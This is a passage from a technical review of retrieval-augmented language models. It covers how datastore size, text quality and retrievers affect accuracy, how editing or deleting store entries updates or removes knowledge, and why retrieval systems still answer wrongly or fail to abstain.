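The average multiplier is 4.9, but the individual figures are sensitive to the curve, which doesn't pass exactly through the five models' scores. Reading both scores off the curve changes the multipliers to about 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The benefit still shrinks with scale, but mostly among the smaller models. The last row also relies on extending the curve to nearly three times the compute of the largest training run.

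The smaller models had trained on only part of the text in the store, so some of the gain could have come from new information. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving the smallest model a store of exactly the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6% on MMLU, achieving about five-sixths of the gain from the full store. Training had evidently left much of that text's useful content out of the weights, or at least had stored it in a form the model could not easily use.

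Copies of the test questions could also explain the gains. Fang and colleagues found that their training data contained 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of those in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They dropped every retrieved document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 with a MATH-500 problem. The MMLU gains hardly changed, while the MATH-500 gains shrank but remained substantial. This filter catches only exact wording, so a rephrased question could still get through.

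The average multiplier was 6.2 for science, technology and mathematics, compared with 3.5 for the social sciences and 2.5 for the humanities, although Fang and colleagues had expected retrieval to help most with recalling facts. The college physics score rose by 16.8 points. They suggest that technical material may be harder to absorb in training, or that a longer prompt gives the model more room to process the problem. Retrieval and a larger model also tended to fix the same kinds of question. Law and psychology were prominent both among the smallest model's errors that only retrieval fixed and among those that only doubling the model's size fixed.

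The largest gain was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of them correctly on its own, 65.7% with retrieval, and 74.0% when a second model re-ranked the results. Fang and colleagues didn't filter this test for overlap because the search is supposed to find pages that state the answer.

SimpleQA results also show how much the preparation of the text matters. With a widely used copy of Wikipedia from 2023, the score was 55.4%. A 2025 extraction made for the study, which kept more of the tables and information boxes, gave 69.0%. Adding all the study's other sources to this extraction, more than a trillion tokens, raised the score to 73.7%, while adding only the non-Wikipedia pages that the test lists as sources for its answers raised it to 85.2%.

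### A scaling law with a term for retrieval

Singh and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They made stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, using either text the model had trained on or text it hadn't. They then fitted a formula to the results on each of nine benchmarks:

L = A · (N/10⁹)^−α + B · (D/10⁹)^−β + L₀ − C · (N/10⁹)^−δ · ( (D/N) / 10 )^−ζ · log( 1 + η · R/10⁹ )

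L is a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and lower is better. The first three terms are a standard scaling law for models without retrieval. A and α describe how the loss falls as the model gets larger, and B and β describe how it falls with more training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain even if both grew without limit.

The last term is the reduction due to retrieval. C sets its overall size. The exponent δ describes how the reduction changes with model size, and ζ describes how it changes with D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. At the same D/N, a model a tenth as large therefore gets 10^0.60 ≈ 4.0 times the reduction. Training a model of a given size on ten times as much text multiplies the reduction by 10^−0.26 ≈ 0.55.

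The logarithm describes the effect of the store's size, and η sets how small a store can be and still help. The fitted η hit its upper limit of one million on every benchmark, so the formula can't show where the benefit begins. It does indicate that, within the sizes tested, each doubling of the store added about the same benefit.

The formula's average error on results it had not been fitted to was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a version in which retrieval helped every model equally. Its error rose to 33% when it was fitted to the five larger models and used to predict the smallest.

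Small stores gave most of the benefit. One stored token per weight, or 3 billion tokens for a 3-billion-weight model, gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. Retrieving unseen text was also only slightly better than retrieving text seen in training, which kept 72–92% of the gain for the three largest models. This agrees well with Fang and colleagues' result for their smallest model.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how many training tokens each stored token could replace. On Natural Questions, the estimate was 0.2 for models trained on about one token per weight, 2.7 at ten tokens per weight and 13.6 at a hundred. It rises because each additional training token improves the model less. The total gain from retrieval can still be small for a heavily trained model.

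### Likelihood and accuracy give opposite answers

Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models and for models with less training on seven of the nine benchmarks. But when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy instead, which was possible on six multiple-choice tests, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval on all six.

Retrieval can raise the probability of the right answer by a larger factor in a small model than in a larger one, yet correct only the larger model's answer. In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.05, and retrieval raises these to 0.04 and 0.10. The right answer is four times as likely as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model starts with 0.20 for the right answer and 0.22 for the wrong one, and retrieval raises only the right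 answer, to 0.26. This is only 1.3 times the original probability, but it is enough for the model to answer correctly. A developer who wants correct answers should therefore give more weight to the accuracy results, which are less favourable to very small models.

### Does a larger store stop helping?

Shao and colleagues saw no saturation, while Singh and colleagues report that it set in early. The store sizes they tested barely overlap, since Singh's largest store held 20 billion tokens and Shao's smallest held about 14 billion.

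Both results are also close to what a logarithm would produce. In Singh and colleagues' formula, with natural logarithms, the store's term is 13.8 for 1 billion tokens and 16.8 for 20 billion, so a 1-billion-weight model gets 82% of the larger store's benefit from one token per weight. At 1.4 trillion tokens the term would be 21.1, about a quarter more than at 20 billion, but this is speculative because the store is 70 times larger than any the formula was fitted to. Logarithmic growth looks like early saturation as a share of the total, but like steady improvement on a logarithmic axis, which Shao and colleagues used. The measured 91% is higher than the formula implies for any of the six models, so some of the flattening seems real.

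A larger store also affects the two kinds of test differently. It is more likely to contain a near-copy of any given passage, which lowers perplexity on ordinary text. A question-answering score improves only when the search finds a passage that changes the model's answer. Singh and colleagues inspected some retrieved passages and found that they were often on the right topic but lacked the answer. Sometimes a passage did supply the missing fact. A model asked when anyone was last on the moon answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 after reading about the Apollo missions. A random sample of 20 billion tokens of web text will lack many such facts, and doubling it may not add the ones needed for a test.

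Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Less LLM, More Documents*, with a store of up to 264 million web pages split into 12 equal parts. On Natural Questions, the first part let models correctly answer 16–21% of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval. The second part added only 3–4%, and gains became small after the fifth or sixth. The larger store helped because the retrieved text contained the answer more often. When it did, the models used it about equally well at every store size.

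The retriever can also limit the benefit. All three studies used dense retrieval, but *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports that BM25 stayed ahead of dense retrieval as the store grew, and beat every other method tested once the store exceeded about 10 million tokens. When Shao and colleagues re-ranked passages using the correct answers, scores rose well above those from an ordinary re-ranker. A flat curve may therefore mean that the retriever is missing useful text, rather than that the store contains no more of it.

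### Smaller stores with better text

MassiveDS is difficult to run because its vectors take up about 12 terabytes and searching them part by part can take minutes. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a smaller store, CompactDS, reasoning that most web text is unnecessary. They filtered their web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion, then added textbooks, papers, mathematics and other sources, bringing the total to 380 billion.

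CompactDS searches in two stages. A compressed index that fits in 456 gigabytes of memory finds up to 1,000 candidates, then a larger encoder, whose full vectors are on disk, picks the best few. This takes less than a second on one machine. CompactDS did slightly better than MassiveDS on MMLU with 4% of the memory, and compressing the index further, to 125 gigabytes, lowered the average score across five benchmarks by only about one point.

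The table compares two Llama models on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MMLU Pro alone | MMLU Pro with store | MATH alone | MATH with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 53.1 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 77.0 |

These gains are larger than one would expect from Shao and colleagues' exam results. The choice of text seems to be one reason. Educational text alone raised the smaller model's MMLU Pro score to 47.4, while the Wikipedia passages used for DPR raised it only to 41.9. In the conference version of the paper, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report relative gains of 34% on MMLU Pro and 14% on MATH.

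Retrieval didn't help on every test. The 70-billion-weight model scored lower with retrieval in physics, biology and chemistry on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to look up.

### Can a small model leave the remembering to a store?

Since kNN-LM, researchers have hoped to build small models that reason well and look up the facts they need. The evidence for this approach is strongest on questions with short factual answers. A model that can copy a name from a passage doesn't need to memorise it, which is why Pythia-1B could match a model 12 times its size.

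On questions that also require reasoning, an external store makes up only part of the difference between a smaller model and a larger one. With CompactDS, the 8-billion-weight Llama closed about three-quarters of its gap to the 70-billion-weight model without retrieval on MMLU Pro, and about a third on MATH. The gap widened again when both models used the store. Better search could narrow it. When Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful of 100 retrieved passages, the smaller model averaged 71.2 on MMLU, MMLU Pro and a set of admission exams, compared with 70.1 for the larger model without retrieval. A real system could not select passages this way because it would not have the answers, but the useful text was already among the 100 passages.

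The exchange also seems to work badly below a certain model size. In Ning and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a model with 4 billion weights and a doubled store matched one with 8 billion and the original store. A model with 0.6 billion weights needed six times as much text to match one with 1.7 billion, and ten times as much on TriviaQA.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports a less encouraging result. Given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-weight model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong alone. It also got wrong 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This was a small test of heavily compressed models, and it used strict exact-match scoring. Counting longer or partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The passages also had to contain the answer's words but did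 not have to support the answer. As a general rule, the result is hard to reconcile with Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0% on SimpleQA, but it does show that finding the right passage isn't always enough.

None of these experiments fully tests the original hope, because every model had trained on ordinary text full of facts. Singh and colleagues split their text randomly between training and the store, but they propose splitting it by purpose, with some text for the model to learn and some for it to look up. A few researchers have begun training models to leave facts out of their weights.

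## Can knowledge be updated or deleted by editing the store?

Editing the store can change a model's answers immediately, without further training. Adding or replacing a fact works well if no outdated text remains in the store. Deleting a fact is harder because it may still be in the model's weights or elsewhere in the store.

### Swapping the whole index

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing RAG's index would update its answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. They then asked the same trained model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

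| Index | Correct for the leaders of 2016 | Correct for the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in all four tests, so the index must account for the difference. The model did just as well with the 2016 index as with the 2018 one it had trained with. The kNN-LM experiments had already shown that swapping stores can adapt a model to a new kind of text, and here a swap changed individual answers.

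But this was an easy test of updating. Every question had the same form and a short answer that Wikipedia states plainly. Replacing the whole index also removed the old pages, so the model rarely retrieved both an old answer and a new one. And RAG's generator, BART, stored little knowledge that could conflict with the retrieved text. A larger model is more likely to have stored the former president's name, and models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when a retrieved document contradicts it.

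### New documents beside old ones

Newer models do adopt updated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. For each reversal, they prepared one document with the current position and one with the old. Four open models with 7 to 72 billion weights followed the current document in 97–100% of trials.

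The models often followed the outdated document too. Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval, about 50 per model in one test. An outdated document made Llama 3.1 8B wrong on 30% of these questions and Qwen2.5 7B wrong on 37%, even though the prompt didn't tell them to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a more knowledgeable model.

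So an editor who adds the new text also has to remove the old text or mark it as obsolete, and a date alone does this poorly. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the question's supposed date from before the reversal to after it. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. Ranking newer documents higher in the search results reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but with wrong dates it could favour the outdated document.

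Nobody can remove all the old pages from the open web. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. To find the source of the errors, they reran the two best systems with only the pages that support the answer, then added the other search results back. Most often, the search had found the right evidence, but the other results misled the model.

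Choosing the newest page wouldn't solve this. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a page from 2026 correctly names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year wins, but that doesn't answer a question about who has the most wins overall, because sound engineers win the award too. Even the reference answers in such tests go out of date. Of the mistakes Hu and colleagues found in them, 76% occurred because the true answer had changed.

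### Why deletion is harder than addition

An editor can add a fact with one passage, provided the model finds and follows it. Deleting a fact is harder because the editor has to block every source the model could get it from, and there are at least two besides the passage itself.

The model's weights are one place where a fact can remain after it is changed or deleted in the store. RAG could answer some questions even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, and today's models hold far more facts in their weights than BART, RAG's generator, did. An updated passage at least contradicts the old fact in the weights. After a deletion, the search may return nothing on the subject, so the model can still answer from its weights.

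A deleted fact may also remain elsewhere in the store. If someone deletes a page that gives a person's birthplace, a page about the town may still list that person among its natives.

Researchers have tried to remove facts from a model's weights by further training, which they call machine unlearning. This tends to damage other knowledge, because the same weights are used for many facts and general abilities. Another approach is to train a model from the start to learn as few specific facts as possible.

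### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built language models that keep facts in a database. They later renamed these models Limited Memory Language Models, or LMLMs. Each database entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The model is meant to learn that people have birth dates, but to look up the dates themselves.

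The first step is to insert lookups into the training text. GPT-4o placed a lookup before each fact in a small sample of passages. Because it had the whole passage as input, some of its lookups relied on later text that a model generating from left to right wouldn't have yet. A second model scored how predictable each lookup was from the preceding text, and the researchers discarded the least predictable tenth. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The values it extracted formed a database of 54.6 million entries.

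After annotation, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" contains the date twice. It begins "Napoleon was born on", followed by a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, the value that the database returns, and then the date as it stood in the original sentence. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss but leaves out the returned value:

loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens except returned values and the marker that closes each lookup

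The model does train on the second occurrence of the date, but it can copy the date from the lookup a few tokens earlier, so memorising it would bring little benefit.

To start a lookup, the trained model writes a marker, then an entity and a relation. The program embeds this query and finds the most similar database entry. If the similarity is at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown". The model then continues writing. Each lookup adds tokens, so both training and generation take more compute.

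Zhao and colleagues compared an LMLM with 382 million weights with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text. They used FactScore, the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The LMLM scored 31.9 and the ordinary model 14.0, while Llama-2-7B, with 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0. The gap was smaller on T-REx, which tests how well a model completes factual statements: the LMLM scored 58.1 and the ordinary model 52.0.

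A 355-million-weight LMLM scored higher on FactScore than a model of the same size with four retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt (23.9 to 20.1), but much lower on T-REx (58.7 to 75.8). The comparison is imperfect because the model with passages was OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Wikipedia text. It still suggests that a database of short facts leaves out much of what full passages contain.

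### Lookups without written queries

An LMLM can store a fact only as an entity, a relation and a value, and a lookup fails if the model words the relation differently from the database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. Its database holds stretches of ordinary text, each keyed by a vector. When the model produces the marker for a fact, its internal vector at that position serves as the query, and the program inserts the text with the closest key.

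Training excludes every marked fact from the next-token loss and adds a retrieval loss. An annotating model writes a question for each fact, and the retrieval loss trains the vector at the fact's marker to match that question's vector, using DPR's in-batch negatives in both directions.

Co-LMLM, with 360 million weights and Wikipedia as its source, scored 21.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 5.6% for the earlier kind of LMLM and 0.3% for an ordinary model. A version trained on web text scored 21.7%, about the same as GPT-4o mini. Most of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong text. Sometimes the model didn't look anything up, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

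### How much stays in the weights?

Both teams switched off the database to see what the models could do without it.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | – |
| LMLM | 31.9 | 58.1 | – |
| LMLM, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Ordinary model, 360 million weights | 10.0 | 46.3 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM | 34.2 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 18.7 | 27.4 | 13.5 |

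Feldman and colleagues take the large drops as evidence that knowledge has moved from the weights to the database. The drops do show that the models depend on the database, but a better way to measure how much knowledge remains in the weights is to compare a model whose database is off with an ordinary model. On T-REx, both designs then score far below the ordinary model, which suggests that they memorised fewer facts. On PopQA, however, Co-LMLM still gets 13.5% right, not far below the ordinary model's 16.2%, and on FactScore it does better than the ordinary model. Some of these answers are probably guesses, since a model can often guess a nationality or an occupation from a name, but the results don't show that the weights hold no facts.

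### Forgetting invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a machine unlearning benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all of them, then has to forget 5%, or ten authors, and keep the rest. TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test that compares the model with one that was never trained on the ten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two.

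Deleting the ten authors' entries was enough for the LMLM to pass, and its other scores didn't fall. A model trained with Negative Preference Optimization, a leading method for training models away from unwanted answers, lost some general ability. Co-LMLM also passed by deletion alone.

TOFU suits this method unusually well because it avoids the two ways a deleted fact usually survives. The authors it describes are fictional, so the model can't have learned about them from Wikipedia, and no other database entry refers to them. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o annotate the entire set, so every fact to be forgotten had an entry they could delete.

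### Tracing where deleted facts come back from

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested separately whether a model can still recover a deleted fact from its weights or from the remaining database entries. For each fact, they deleted the entry and any equivalent entries under other names for the same entity and relation. They asked the 382-million-weight LMLM each question three times: with the full database, after the deletion with retrieval still on, and after the deletion with retrieval off. A correct answer with retrieval off points to the weights, while one that appears after deletion only with retrieval on must have come through the remaining entries.

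They ran 12,228 such deletions, using the database that Zhao and colleagues had released and twelve small ones of their own about countries, politicians and sports. The small databases came in four types, designed to make deletion fail in different ways.

| Database | Correct with everything in place | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
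| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries on the same subject with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Added entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. Nearly all the surviving answers came from neighbouring entries. In one example, the researchers deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model still answered correctly because the search found another entry that gave the city as the seat of the US government. The wording of the question had little effect on how many facts survived.

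The highest figure, 13.6%, looks small partly because the model answered only a third of those questions correctly before deletion. It kept about two-fifths of that accuracy afterwards. But Raeesi and Roed set the program to return the closest entry even when its similarity was below 0.6, which made it easier for a neighbouring entry to supply the answer. Zhao and colleagues' version would have returned "unknown" in those cases. The small databases held about 100 to 240 facts each, so the percentages show what can go wrong but don't predict how often it would in a large system.

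The 0.11% figure for the weights may be too low. A model of the same size and design completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements with its database off. T-REx is an easier test, since it accepts the right word anywhere among the first five and allows for guessing. But the audit's settings also pushed the model to attempt lookups, and with retrieval off, a failed lookup gave it "unknown" to continue from. The audit therefore shows that the model rarely produces a deleted fact in normal use. Someone who blocked the lookups and forced it to answer might extract more deleted facts.

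### Who decides what the model forgets?

Raeesi and Roed conclude that in this kind of system, the database administrator controls forgetting more than the model does. The administrator has to decide which entries count as the same fact, and the Washington example shows how hard that is. The capital and the seat of government are different relations, so someone could want to delete one and keep the other, but the model can name the city as long as either entry remains.

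One proposal is to delete every entry whose embedding lies within a certain distance of the target. This would catch more rewordings, but a wide limit would also delete facts that nobody asked to remove. Another proposal is to store each fact once and make alternative names point to that record, which solves the problem of aliases but not of related facts. Deletion is harder in an ordinary text store, where a passage usually contains many facts and may imply the target fact without stating it.

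An unwanted fact is still easier to remove from the store than from a model's weights, which have no list of entries to check. An administrator can list the store's remaining entries, see which one produced an answer and delete it.

### Keeping copyrighted text out of the weights

Legal requests often call for removing a text rather than a fact. A publisher may withdraw permission to use its books, or a person may ask a company to erase their data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Min, Gururangan and colleagues designed a system for such requests in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They trained the model's weights only on text with low legal risk and put everything else in an editable store.

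Min and colleagues trained their main model, which has 1.3 billion weights, on public-domain works and material under permissive software licences. Nearly 60% of this text is computer code and 27% is legal text, so the model was weak on most other subjects. They then added stores of up to a billion tokens each, one for each kind of test text, such as news, books or emails. They tried both kNN-LM and placing a retrieved passage in the prompt. They compared the results with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with higher legal risk. The figures below are average perplexities on eight kinds of text, most of which were not in the main model's training data.

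| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO, no store | 19.0 |
| SILO, retrieved passage in the prompt | 16.9 |
| SILO, kNN-LM | 12.0 |
| Pythia, no store | 11.3 |

With kNN-LM, the store closed 91% of the gap to Pythia on average. SILO beat Pythia on news and emails, but on books the store closed only 28% of the gap. The set-up also assumed that a suitable store was available for each kind of text. Later tests of kNN-LM showed that lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better writing, although SILO with a store did match Pythia on ten text-labelling tasks, averaging 71.1 against 70.8.

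Min and colleagues tested the effect of removing text from the store, using the seven *Harry Potter* novels. They measured how well the model predicted each novel when the store contained the other six and when it contained none of the seven. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six novels, 16.5 without them and 17.4 with no store at all. Removing the novels therefore took away most of the store's benefit, and the remaining benefit came from other books.

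Once a text is removed from the store, it can't contribute to any prediction, provided the weights were trained without it. This guarantee holds for a single document or a whole collection, but it covers only the copy that the operator removes. A review that quotes the novel at length would stay in the store until someone found it, much like the neighbouring entries in the LMLM audit. Most current systems add a store to a model already trained on a large part of the web, so deleting a book from the store doesn't remove what the weights learned from it.

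Min and colleagues argue only that being able to credit and withdraw sources would strengthen a defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without a licence. Their design doesn't remove the need for permission to put a copyrighted work in the store, and the model can still copy the work while it is there.

### Withdrawing part of the network

A later project with some of the same researchers made parts of the network itself removable. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues started with a model trained on public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes most of it and trains a module, called an expert, on private data. The owner then shares the expert without sharing the text. In the combined model, a component called the router chooses up to four experts for each token at each layer. The operator can withdraw an owner's data by removing that owner's expert,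 without retraining.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. Adding all seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

An expert can reveal some of its training text while it remains in the model. Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. For 0.7% of the documents, at least one continuation was nearly identical to the original, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection. The researchers recommend extra privacy protection during training if the data is sensitive.

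FlexOlmo avoids searching a store at every token, and owners never have to share their text. But an owner can withdraw only a whole collection, and would have to retrain the expert to remove one article. With SILO, the operator can delete that article and leave everything else in place.

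## Why do models with retrieval still give wrong answers?

A system with retrieval can fail because its search misses the evidence, or because the model misuses evidence that the search found. If "found" means that the retrieved passages contain the answer, then

P(correct) = P(found) · P(correct | found) + P(missed) · P(correct | missed)

The last probability is usually above zero. For RAG on Natural Questions, it was 11.8%.

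The formula shows whether a better retriever or a better reader would help more. Here are two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| P(found) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(correct \| found) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| P(correct \| missed) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P(correct) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| P(correct) if P(found) rises by 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| P(correct) if P(correct \| found) rises by 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

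System A gains more from better retrieval than from better reading, and the opposite is true for System B. In general, raising P(found) by one point raises overall accuracy by P(correct | found) − P(correct | missed) points, while raising P(correct | found) by one point raises it by P(found) points. Once a search finds most of the evidence, the larger gains come from better reading.

Many current systems seem to resemble System B. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using the game's wiki as the store. For 700 questions that the wiki could answer, a single search returned the right passage 91.0% of the time. The models' average score was 68.5%, compared with 24.3% without retrieval. Missed passages can explain at most 9 of the 31.5 points the models lost, so they lost at least 22.5 points with the right passage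 in the prompt. The 91.0% overstates how well the search works, though, because Thakur and colleagues had discarded candidate questions when a similar but wider search failed to find the answer.

### What a single vector can miss

Dense retrieval represents each passage by one vector, which limits the sets of passages that a search can return. Suppose each vector is a single number, and three passages have the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks 3 and 2 highest, and a negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest, so no query can return 1 and 3 without 2. With two numbers per vector, the passages can be placed at the corners of a triangle so that a search can return any pair.

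Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a general limit. Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k of them, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ above all the others. All vectors have length 1 and d entries. Queries for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit in d dimensions. This gives

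number of possible sets = C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair of documents, 425 to return every possible set of 100, and 3,296 to return every possible set of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

No real search engine has to return every possible set of documents, but Weller and colleagues argue that people increasingly ask for unusual combinations, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and that existing tests cover a tiny fraction of them. Their benchmark, LIMIT, tests many combinations at once. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct profiles, drawn from a group of only 46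 people who are paired in almost every possible way.

The task is trivial for a person, but the embedding models struggled to place 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100. When the store held only the 46 relevant profiles, the best model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. BM25 had a nearly perfect score on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

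The geometric limit can't be the main reason for these failures. For pairs from 46 documents, the formula requires only three dimensions, and Weller and colleagues found that 12 were enough when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers. The models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. Training one of these models on similar examples barely helped, so the encoders seem to be bad at recording many separate details in one vector, even when they have enough dimensions. The same weakness appeared in 2019, when ORQA confused the publication dates of two books in a series.

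Matching words can also miss documents that use synonyms for the words in the query. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set of profiles with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%. Combining the two kinds of search, as Thakur and colleagues did, guards against both problems.

### Questions that need several facts

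If a question needs three passages and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all three only 73% of the time. The real figure is often lower, because the query needed to find one passage may depend on information in another, as in the question about *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*.

Scores are much lower on questions that require facts from several articles. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, ran the same standard system on seven question sets. It scored 88.6 on TriviaQA, but 45.4 and 42.3 on two sets of these multi-article questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of that difference arises because the answers are harder to work out from the retrieved text, rather than because searches fail. Designers can have the system split such a question into simpler ones, or let the model direct the search.

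### Distracting and incomplete passages

Irrelevant passages can mislead a model. Lee, Kim and colleagues argue that models need to learn both to decline when the passages are useless and to pick out the answer when it is mixed with irrelevant text. They trained these two skills separately. First they identified the parts of the network most active on irrelevant passages and trained them so that the model stops without answering. Then they trained a larger part of the network to extract only the relevant evidence. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 60.1 to 66.3. Re-ranking the passages without this training gave 59.7.

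Models can tolerate some loss of evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that when passages were partly degraded but the questions were still answerable, small models' exact match on the questions they answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

Retrieving more text does little to prevent wrong answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions the text had enough information to answer, but raising it to 10,000 added almost nothing. Since models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, the last 4,000 tokens would probably have made the evidence harder to use.

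### Knowing when the passages aren't enough

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This judgment doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can make it while running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

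Models from 2024 often answered wrongly when the context was insufficient, but they were right in 35–62% of such cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, and in others the passage contained one missing fact and the model could supply the rest. Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to decide when to answer, based on whether the context was sufficient and how confident the model was. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%.

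They also found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The drop is partly justified, since retrieval made many of those questions answerable.

Thakur and colleagues separated the two effects by writing 300 questions whose answers were not in the store or, as far as they could tell, in the models' training data. The store held the *Minecraft* wiki as of March 2025, and the questions were about features added to the wiki later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4, but the right response without that information is to say that it is missing. With retrieval, Gemma 4 31B did so. Qwen3 32B answered that the item didn't exist and gave 0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up the answer 8.

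| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Answer score, answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Retrieval therefore made these models much more likely to abstain when they lacked an answer, the opposite of what the 2024 abstention rates suggest. But letting the model retrieve more passages undid a quarter of that improvement and hardly raised accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, then searched again and answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from the extra text or from the repeated prompts about whether that text was sufficient.

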